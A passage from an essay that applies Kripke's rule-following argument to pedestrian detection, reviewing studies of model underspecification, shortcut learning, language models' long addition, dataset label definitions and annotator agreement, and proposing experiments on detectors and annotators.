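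Models can also agree for different reasons. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, trained 100 models on descriptions of real driving scenes to predict what the car would do, such as steer left at normal speed. The models' scores were within 2% of one another, but the team's estimates of which features each prediction depended on differed considerably between models. Some of that difference may come from the estimating method, but if the reasons do differ, the models' predictions will diverge in any scene where one model's reason holds and another's doesn't.

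### Two rules that fit every label

Aaronson and colleagues imagined a red pixel in the corner of every training photograph, and Monin (2026) tested a similar case in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*. Small networks learned to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, using images in which a coloured pixel in the upper left corner always indicated the correct group. A network could match every label by using either the digit or the pixel. Monin first checked that the network could learn the digits without the pixel, reaching at least 95% accuracy, then trained many copies on images with the pixel and tested them on images without it.

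Some seeds produced copies that ended more than 45 points worse without the pixel, while others produced copies with no lasting loss. Many copies did about equally well on both kinds of image at first, and a gap opened only later in training. Monin fitted a simple program that used the last 100 training steps, but no tests on pixel-free images, to predict whether a lasting gap would open in the next 200. It was right 74% of the time on new copies of the same network, where guessing would be right half the time, but only 58% of the time on a network of another design. The training steps therefore give some evidence of which rule a copy will follow, but the evidence is weak.

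In another experiment the networks favoured the wrong rule. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, used images of three handwritten digits in which the colour of the ink tracked the size of the digit. After training on 60,000 examples, the networks made no errors on held-back images. The researchers then edited one digit at a time so that colour and shape no longer matched. The networks' answers conflicted with shape-based labels on 26% of the edits. Colour-based labels conflict with shape-based labels at the same rate, as one would expect if the networks had learned to read the colours.

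More images of the same kind would not have helped, as the paper proves. Suppose two rules fit all the data but disagree on a share d of the permitted edits. On each of those edits, a learner's answer can match only one of the rules, so its error rates under the two rules must add up to at least d, and one of them must be at least d/2. If d is 26%, the learner risks being wrong on 13% of edits or more. Adding images in which colour and size still match does not change d. Likewise, more film of people walking does not reduce the disagreement between the intended class of pedestrians and one with a speed limit.

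Unlabelled images from the place of use don't settle how a model should classify new cases either. Some systems change their parameters after release to make their predictions on new images more confident. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran one such method on badly blurred photographs with five seeds. All five runs reached almost the same value of the quantity they were minimising, between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9 to 45.1%. The run with the lowest value was only 34.6% accurate. The team proposes keeping several adjusted copies and combining their predictions.

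A stated requirement can do more, because it removes some of the rivals. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, trained two kinds of model on the same records of prostate cancer patients to predict ten-year survival. The models differed greatly in how they related cancer stage to survival, and both sometimes predicted better survival at a later stage with everything else equal, which doctors don't expect. The researchers surveyed clinicians about which relationships should go only one way, built the answers into the training of one kind of model, and found no loss of performance. The makers of a video-based detector could similarly require that a person never be classified as something else for moving faster. That would exclude the class with a speed limit, but someone would have to think of speed first.

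### Kripke's argument applied to language models

Barman and colleagues started from Kripke's argument and tested ten language models on problems that included sums much longer than 68 + 57. They argue that a model's training data corresponds to Jones's past sums, so a good score on any fixed set of problems can't show that the model has the rule.

In their main test of repeated rule-following, the researchers stated the rule in the question, so the models didn't have to guess it. Each step adds the last digits of the two numbers and any carry, records the resulting digit, and moves on to the digits that remain. For Kripke's 68 and 57, the first step is 8 + 7 = 15, which gives 5 and a carry of 1. The second is 6 + 5 + 1 = 12, which gives 2 and a carry of 1, so the sum is 125. Longer numbers need more steps, but the rule stays the same. The researchers used 100 pairs at each length from 5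 to 35 digits, and asked for every intermediate state as well as the sum.

Alibaba's Qwen3-32B got 90% of the five-digit sums right and 39% of the 35-digit sums. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fell from 82% to 0%, and the smaller models were below 5% by 25 digits. Of Qwen's 90 correct five-digit sums, only 24 came with a correct sequence of steps. In the other 66, the model didn't carry out the rule as written. The pattern matters more than the scores, because these models are much weaker than the best of late 2026.

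In a separate experiment, the team fine-tuned small models on sums up to a certain length and tested them on slightly longer ones, much as Wittgenstein's teacher tested the pupil beyond 1000. The last row of the table shows results with an added scheme that marks which column each digit belongs to, though the model still has to learn how to add and carry. The scores are percentages of sums with every digit right.

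| Model | Longest numbers in training | Lengths in training | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, columns marked | 20 digits | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |

The last two rows used the same kind of examples, so the difference comes from marking the columns. Barman and colleagues conclude that this added bias is "doing most of the work". The comparison cleanly measures how far a built-in preference, rather than the examples, can determine what a learner does next.

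Two lessons from the experiments apply to pedestrian detection. A correct output on a familiar case is weak evidence of how the model reached it, as the 66 unexplained sums illustrate. Giving a model a written rule also doesn't guarantee that it will apply the rule, which matters to anyone who hopes that a vision-language model will follow labelling instructions.

The results on long sums don't show that the class of pedestrians is open. Addition has an answer that doesn't depend on the model, and the researchers chose it for that reason. Anyone can check a 35-digit sum with a calculator, but there is no such check for whether a traveller on a motorised suitcase is a pedestrian. Low scores on long sums also look more like calculation errors than like quus. Jones, meaning quus, would have answered 5 every time, whereas a model that loses track of a carry may not be following a rival rule.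 The team also didn't train copies of one model with different seeds, so their results show how far models depart from addition but little about how far they depart from each other.

### Models that agree with one another

Some evidence points towards agreement. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a team trained a model for an image-based task twelve times. Of 1,000 test items, the model got 92.0% right in every run and 1.8% wrong in every run, and the outcome varied between runs for the other 6.2%. Bui and colleagues compared three detector designs over 333 categories and found that fine-tuning tended to damage the same categories in each. After allowing for how well each design had covered a category beforehand, the losses were positively correlated for every pair of designs, with coefficients between 0.18 and 0.58. The designs had no pretraining run in common, although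 all three had learned from COCO. The correlations are moderate, and the team can't say what the vulnerable categories share, but losses that were entirely due to chance wouldn't produce them.

Older evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a network misclassify them. In a famous case, a change too small for people to see made a network switch its label for an image from "panda" to "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence. Researchers first expected that only the network an image was built for would misclassify it. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, recounts their surprise when other networks did too, often giving the same wrong label.

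The philosopher Buckner builds on a 2019 explanation by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. They trained networks only on altered images whose labels looked wrong to people, yet the networks still classified ordinary photographs well. When they filtered a training set to remove features that people can't perceive, networks trained on it were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. So the networks had apparently been using patterns that really are associated with cats and dogs, and different networks had found the same ones.

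This revives Goodman's riddle. Quine had answered it by appealing to the sense of similarity that evolution gave people. Buckner points out that this defence shows at most that our sense of similarity has served us well, not that no other would. Networks that never went through human evolution may project predicates that we can't see. If those predicates predict reliably, a follower of Quine has little ground for rejecting them, because, unlike grue, they have already passed tests on new cases.

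Buckner doesn't conclude that science should adopt them, because some may be artefacts, like lens flare in a photograph. Flare is a good clue to where the sun is, but it isn't part of the scene. Buckner therefore calls for a theory that would distinguish artefacts of deep learning from real features that people miss. A detector might likewise learn a faint trace that one manufacturer's camera leaves around moving people. The trace would predict the annotators' labels on every test image but be absent from images taken with next year's camera.

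The issue is narrower for pedestrians than for protein folding, one of Buckner's examples of a science that might benefit from patterns people can't see. Such a pattern may be excellent evidence that somebody is there, for instance in a night image where annotators missed a man in dark clothes. But if it leads every detector to draw a box around a printed poster, no one at the company will decide that posters are pedestrians, because the makers want to protect people and will judge the pattern by that purpose. Networks can also agree on the wrong rule, as the ones that read ink colour did, so their agreement can't by itself support the claim that labels fix the intended class.

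Human and machine judgments of similarity partly overlap. Buckner describes an experiment in which Zhou and Firestone showed people nonsense images that fool networks and asked which label a computer would choose. For most of the images, people guessed correctly well above chance. They could see what object an image resembled while knowing that it didn't show that object.

### An experiment on a pedestrian detector

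None of these experiments trained many copies of a pedestrian detector on the same labels and compared their outputs on kinds of people missing from those labels. A carmaker or university group could run such an experiment with existing methods.

Researchers testing this would first remove some kinds of case, such as skateboarders, people crawling and riders of motorised suitcases, from both the training and the held-back images. Then they would train copies that differ only in seed. To have a 95% chance of including at least one copy of a kind that training produces 5% of the time, they need 59 copies, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. They should repeat this with a second network design, and train half the copies of each design from scratch, since a network pretrained on captioned photographs has probably already been trained on images of skateboarders. They would discard any copy that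 scored noticeably below the best on the held-back images. They would also set each copy's confidence threshold so that all copies drew the same number of false boxes on those images. Otherwise, copies that differed in how readily they drew boxes would seem to disagree about the class.

The test scenes need to vary one thing at a time. On a closed track, the same actor in the same clothes could walk, crawl, ride a skateboard and sit on a motorised suitcase at the same spot, and a mannequin could take the same poses. For each scene the experimenters would record the share p of copies that draw a box labelled "pedestrian". Two random copies give the same output with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 96% when p is 0.98, 82% when p is 0.9 and 50% when p is 0.5. The walking actor is the baseline, since copies will disagree about some walkers only because those walkers are small or badly lit.

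If p is near 0 or 1 for the crawling person, and the same in both designs, training extends the labels in one way there, and the learner's preferences explain why. If the copies agree within each design but the designs differ, the labels determine less than they seemed to, and a change of supplier could change who counts as a pedestrian. If p is well away from 0 and 1 in scenes where the walker is an easy case, the result would depend on the seed as well as on the labels and the design.

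The next step would be to label some of the scenes that split the copies, retrain them all and measure p again. Khanzadeh and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure. It keeps a list of candidate rules that fit the evidence so far, finds a permitted edit on which two of them disagree, tries that edit on the network, and crosses out the candidates that predicted the wrong result. It stops when no permitted edit separates those that remain. On their coloured digits this took an average of 13.6 edits per image. The result is a guarantee only if the network's actual rule was on the original list. When a network worked in a way that no candidate allowed for, twenty random edits refuted 69% of the guarantees. Experimenters testing pedestrian detectors would have to draw up their own list, and should keep some random scenes in reserve for the same check.

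A result near 0, with almost all the copies ignoring the skateboarder, would show that training reliably selects one class from the labels, and that this class has something like a speed limit.

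## Do people agree about new cases?

Calling this a speed limit implies that the detectors are wrong about the skateboarder, which requires a standard other than their own outputs. In practice, that standard is what people say when they look at the picture. So sampling guarantees and written descriptions also depend on people agreeing, as the practice view does. The errors in a sampling guarantee are counted against labels that people supply, and a written description helps only if its readers apply it the same way. If annotators split evenly over the skateboarder, a detector that never labels skateboarders as pedestrians agrees with half of them.

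### How different projects draw the class

Dataset makers have already had to decide such cases, and have done so differently. *nuScenes*, recorded in Boston and Singapore, has 23 kinds of object. For its detection challenge, its makers "merge similar classes and remove classes that have less than 10000 annotations", leaving ten. Adults, children, construction workers and police officers all became "pedestrian". Wheelchairs, strollers and "personal mobility" (small devices that carry one person) became "void", meaning they belong to no class in the challenge.

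The 10,000-annotation threshold alone doesn't explain this, because the *data card nuScenes* lists only 727 annotations of police officers and 503 of wheelchairs. The makers kept the police officers because they judged them similar enough to adults to merge. Wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility also come under the heading "human.pedestrian" in the full category names. If the makers had merged everything under that heading, the class would have had 222,164 annotations instead of 220,194. Because they didn't, a detector that ignored every wheelchair in the challenge would lose no points.

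*Mixed Signals*, a 2025 dataset of laser scans from several vehicles and a roadside unit, defines pedestrians as "Individuals traveling on foot", including people walking or running. This is almost the dictionary entry that the 2021 white paper faulted for leaving out wheelchair users. The published instructions for annotators are less tidy than the definition. Annotators had to draw one box around a pedestrian and the stroller she was pushing, and leave out reflections, which can look like real objects in laser data. For unclear objects, one rule is "Do not label" and another is to use an "unsure" category, which isn't in the list of categories. The table for edge cases has no rulings. Mopeds count as motorcycles in the definitions but as personal mobility vehicles in the instructions.

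Rasch and Pai (2026), in *MicroVision*, adapted a definition from the US road safety agency for images of Gothenburg taken from bicycles, from scooters and on foot. A pedestrian is a person who is "walking or sitting, provided they were not on a vehicle". Somebody pushing a bicycle gets two boxes, one as a pedestrian and one for the bicycle, while somebody pushing a child's buggy gets a single box that leaves out the buggy. People getting onto a bicycle or electric scooter are one of the borderline cases that make "pedestrian" a vague word, and here they count as riders.

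Labelling schemes differ on whether sitting people are pedestrians. The KITTI dataset has a separate class for them. Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, told annotators to count seated people as pedestrians, but gave wheelchair users their own category. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, rechecked the pedestrians in KITTI. They asked whether each object was a real human and what the person was doing, and counted only real humans who were walking, running or standing. Under this rule a person crawling across the road is probably not a pedestrian, since the closest available answers were "Sitting/Lying down" and "Other activity". Requiring a real human excludes mannequins and posters, and would also exclude a humanoid robot. The class lists of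 nuScenes and Mixed Signals have no entry for mannequins or robots.

ASAM, an industry body that publishes standards for describing simulated traffic, is moving wheelchairs out of the pedestrian class. ASAM's *Enumeration PedestrianCategory*, from the draft of version 1.4 of its OpenSCENARIO standard, marks "wheelchair" as deprecated and directs users to a vehicle category of the same name. "Animal" remains a category of pedestrian. These simulations therefore class a dog as a pedestrian and a wheelchair as a vehicle, which reverses the labels in the six-object table.

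| | Person in a wheelchair | Person on a bench |
|---|---|---|
| *nuScenes* challenge | no class | pedestrian |
| *Mixed Signals* | no ruling | no ruling |
| Rasch and Pai | depends on whether a wheelchair is a vehicle | pedestrian |
| Fernández Llorca and colleagues | separate category | pedestrian |
| Penquitt and colleagues | not a pedestrian | not a pedestrian |
| ASAM | vehicle | no ruling |

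There is little more agreement about the fast skateboarder. Rasch and Pai's definition excludes anyone on a vehicle, and the nuScenes challenge excludes personal mobility. A company that pooled these datasets without relabelling them would train its detector on contradictory examples, and a test on images from only one dataset would not reveal the problem.

### How often annotators agree

People agree much more within a single project. Fernández Llorca and colleagues had five annotators label the means of transport of the same 5,000-plus people from six driving datasets. The options were pedestrian, bicycle, wheelchair, personal mobility device or unknown. Two annotators picked at random gave the same answer 95.0% of the time.

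Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since most of the people were walking. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which subtracts chance agreement from observed agreement and divides the result by the largest value it could have. Here chance agreement was 68.8%, so kappa was (0.950 − 0.688) / (1 − 0.688) = 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The same annotators also sorted people by age, and agreed 94.7% of the time. But almost everyone in the images was an adult, so chance agreement was 90.9% and kappa was only 0.42. The 94.7% mostly reflected agreement about adults and gave little information about agreement on children.

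Unusual pedestrians raise the same problem. Wheelchair users made up at most 0.09% of the people in any of the six datasets, and users of personal mobility devices at most 0.44%. At each dataset's rates, the shared sample probably included about four wheelchair users and a dozen people on devices. A kappa of 0.84 is good evidence that these annotators could tell walkers from cyclists, but it barely depends on whether they agreed on the cases that the datasets treat differently.

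The figures also come from people who had trained together. Before the main work, the five annotators and a coordinator labelled a set of images in the same room, wrote their answers on paper and compared them. Their criteria differed more at first, but they reached a consensus as they discussed the images, and the team wrote it into the guidelines. This is close to the teaching by correction that Wittgenstein described, and it means the study measured a practice its members had already taught one another.

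Rasch and Pai had three annotators label 258 images independently. Kappa for pedestrians was 0.81 overall, 0.79 for small figures and about 0.94 for medium and large ones. This suggests that most of the disagreement was about whether there was somebody in the distance, not about what a pedestrian is. The method can't confirm this, because it matched two annotators' boxes only if they had the same class, so missing a person would look much the same as calling that person a cyclist.

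Penquitt and colleagues asked eleven people about each box, "Is the object a pedestrian?", and estimated the share of people who would say yes, with a 95% interval. The average interval was 0.41 wide. Eleven identical answers give a width of 0.26 and a nine-to-two split gives 0.43, so unanimity must have been uncommon. When the question was split into "real human" and "activity", the average width fell to 0.29, although that figure uses twice as many answers. The researchers report that agreement was usually high in their final labels, which used still more answers. People seem to agree more readily about whether someone is human and what they are doing than about whether they are a pedestrian, as one would expect if deciding who is a pedestrian involves a further question.

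Agreement is lower where there is no fixed list of classes. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that takes a short phrase, such as "striped cat", and outlines everything in an image that fits it. The paper calls this task "intrinsically ambiguous". A "mouse" can be an animal or a device, people differ over what is "large", and a mirror may or may not include its frame. An example doesn't remove the ambiguity, since a box around one dog could mean all dogs or only dogs of that colour or breed, just as Wittgenstein's listener could misunderstand a definition of "two" given by pointing at two nuts.

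Three people independently annotated each phrase in the researchers' most carefully labelled test set. To compare two people's annotations, the researchers scored from 0 to 100 how closely their outlines matched where the phrase applied, then multiplied that score by the correlation between their judgements of whether it applied at all. They did this for pairs chosen at random and for whichever pair agreed best on each phrase.

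| | Match of outlines | Agreement that the phrase applies | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 63.4 | 0.87 | 55.5 |
| Closest pair | 77.0 | 0.99 | 76.2 |

Carion and colleagues take the gap between the rows as a sign that the task is inherently ambiguous. They therefore compare the model with all three annotations and keep its best score, so that it isn't penalised for choosing one valid reading over another. This is a sensible way to score a model, but the gap is weak evidence of ambiguity. At least two of any three yes-or-no answers must match, so the closest pair will nearly always agree about whether a phrase applies. Choosing the best of three pairs would also raise the score if the annotators differed only through carelessness. The 0.87 for random pairs is more informative because it shows that trained annotators sometimes disagreed about whether the thing was in the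 image at all, as they did over whether a vehicle was a "Jeep".

Annotators can agree with each other and still miss objects. *BMD-45* (2026), which presents a set of traffic-camera images with labelled vehicles, reports a kappa of 0.86, and any five annotators reproduced the final consensus label 98.2% of the time. It then compares the consensus with labels drawn by experts: 78.4% of the boxes appeared in both sets, and 15.7% appeared only in the experts'. The annotators had all started from the same pre-drawn boxes, which may have led them to agree and to overlook the same vehicles.

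Another possible standard is what the car ought to do, but people disagree about that too. For *CoLT-Drive* (2026), three annotators listed every acceptable driving response to each of 1,768 scenes, and their lists were identical for 78.5% of them. Even one extra option counted as disagreement, and the disputes were mostly about degree, such as how cautiously to slow down or which way to steer. Two people who disagree about slowing from 50 to 40 km/h may still agree that the car must not hit the traveller on the suitcase. Considering the label's purpose therefore resolves more than the measured disagreement suggests, but it doesn't determine which class the traveller belongs to.

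### Stipulations, slips and divergences

Two labels can differ for several reasons, and some matter more than others to whether the class is settled. One project may have adopted a rule for its own purposes (a stipulation), or an annotator may have given a label they would withdraw after a second look (a slip). A divergence is a difference that remains when both people can see the object clearly, have the same instructions and have had time to think.

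Most differences between datasets are stipulations. The full nuScenes category list puts wheelchairs under "pedestrian" and the nuScenes challenge leaves them out, but this is unlikely to mean that the dataset's makers held conflicting views about wheelchairs. An annotator who moved from Rasch and Pai's project to Mixed Signals would start including strollers in the pedestrian's box without changing her mind about what a pedestrian is.

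Annotators often make slips, even in well-known datasets. Penquitt and colleagues found that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or badly placed. Some of these may be stipulations rather than slips, because many of the people they added are small and KITTI's makers marked some regions as areas they didn't intend to label. Fernández Llorca and colleagues show a clearer slip. In one image, four annotators labelled one person a pedestrian and the person's neighbour a cyclist, while a fifth swapped the two labels, presumably by clicking on the wrong box.

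They treat a four-to-one split as a likely error and a three-to-two split as a sign that the boundary between two labels is unclear. Their counts allow a rough test of this. Excluding answers of "unknown", the five annotators were unanimous about the means of transport of 5,213 people, split four to one over 114 and split three to two over 15. If every split came from independent slips, each annotator would have to slip about once in 230 labels to produce the 114 four-to-one splits. At that rate, we would expect only about one three-to-two split in the whole sample, not 15.

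Independent slips therefore cannot explain most of the 15. The cause could be a divergence, or a dark or crowded image that misled two annotators at once. Those 15 people are only about 0.3% of the sample, but the sample contained very few of the cases where one would expect divergence, and the annotators had already discussed their differences.

Companies often don't separate these causes. The interview study *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) attributes disagreement to "subjective judgments, ambiguous guidelines, or inconsistent interpretation", and classes all of it as annotation error. That makes sense when annotators fail to produce a correct label, but less sense for a divergence, where there may be no correct label until a supervisor rules. If a company treats a divergence as a slip and adopts the majority's label, it makes a ruling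 without noticing.

### What the sceptic's argument predicts

Kripke's argument doesn't predict that people will disagree about new cases. The sceptic asks what makes the shared answer correct, and a thousand annotators agreeing about every image wouldn't settle that. Low disagreement is therefore evidence for the practice view but not against the sceptic. If people often disagreed about ordinary cases, that would count against both the practice view and Kripke's own appeal to a community.

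Calling a label a slip assumes there was already a standard that the annotator failed to meet, and the sceptic asks where that standard comes from. Stipulations fit the finitists' account, since somebody decides a case that earlier uses had left open. Divergence is closest to the sceptic's own examples, such as Wittgenstein's pupil, who doesn't withdraw 1004 when the teacher objects.

The disagreements that these teams describe are about distant figures, unclear images and the edges of categories, as one would expect with a vague word. Wittgenstein's pupil, however, diverges at an ordinary step, where nobody else hesitates. None of the teams describes an annotator who marked walkers correctly for a month and then, in good faith, left out the next one. The lack of such disagreement suggests that people share preferences about how to go on, as Quine thought, which is why a few examples are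 usually enough to teach a person.

### Telling the causes apart

Published datasets are poorly suited to separating the three causes because they usually contain only the final label, after majority votes and corrections have removed the evidence of who disagreed. The labelling process is often private too. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) report in *nuScenes Revisited* that the labelling company Scale AI annotated nuScenes with "multiple rounds of undocumented quality assurance", and that papers on driving datasets rarely discuss such checks. The nuScenes team then made its own corrections. To find out how often annotators disagreed about a wheelchair, a researcher would need every annotator's original answer and the instructions in force when it was given.

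A better test would reuse the closed-track scenes proposed for the detectors. Researchers would show them to people from several labelling companies who had not trained together and ask them, without instructions, who is a pedestrian. With a hundred people, the share who say yes would be accurate to within about ten percentage points. Random samples contain hardly any unusual cases, and choosing the scenes deliberately also avoids this problem.

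The researchers would then change one thing at a time. After a few weeks they would show the same scenes again, mixed with others. An annotator who answers differently the second time either slipped or had no settled view. Next they would show a closer and brighter view, to remove differences caused by not seeing the actor properly. Finally they would give everyone the same written rules, say Rasch and Pai's, and later a different set. Answers that change with the rules depend on what the rules stipulate. If two people still disagree about a case that the rules seem to cover, they apply some word in the rules differently.

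Varying the scenes in small steps would also help. If the actor rides the suitcase at 5, 10, 15 and 20 km/h, an annotator who thinks speed matters should change her answer once, at about the same speed each time. An annotator who is guessing will switch back and forth. Only the consistent annotator has a rival class, meaning one that fits the shared examples and gives definite answers beyond them.

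The results could then be compared with the detectors' results. If 98 people in 100 call the skateboarder a pedestrian and nearly every detector does not detect them, the detectors are wrong by the only standard that the makers and the annotators share. If people are still split 50 to 50 after a second look, a clearer view and common rules, the company has to make a ruling. On the practice view, the detectors are neither right nor wrong about skateboarders until it does.
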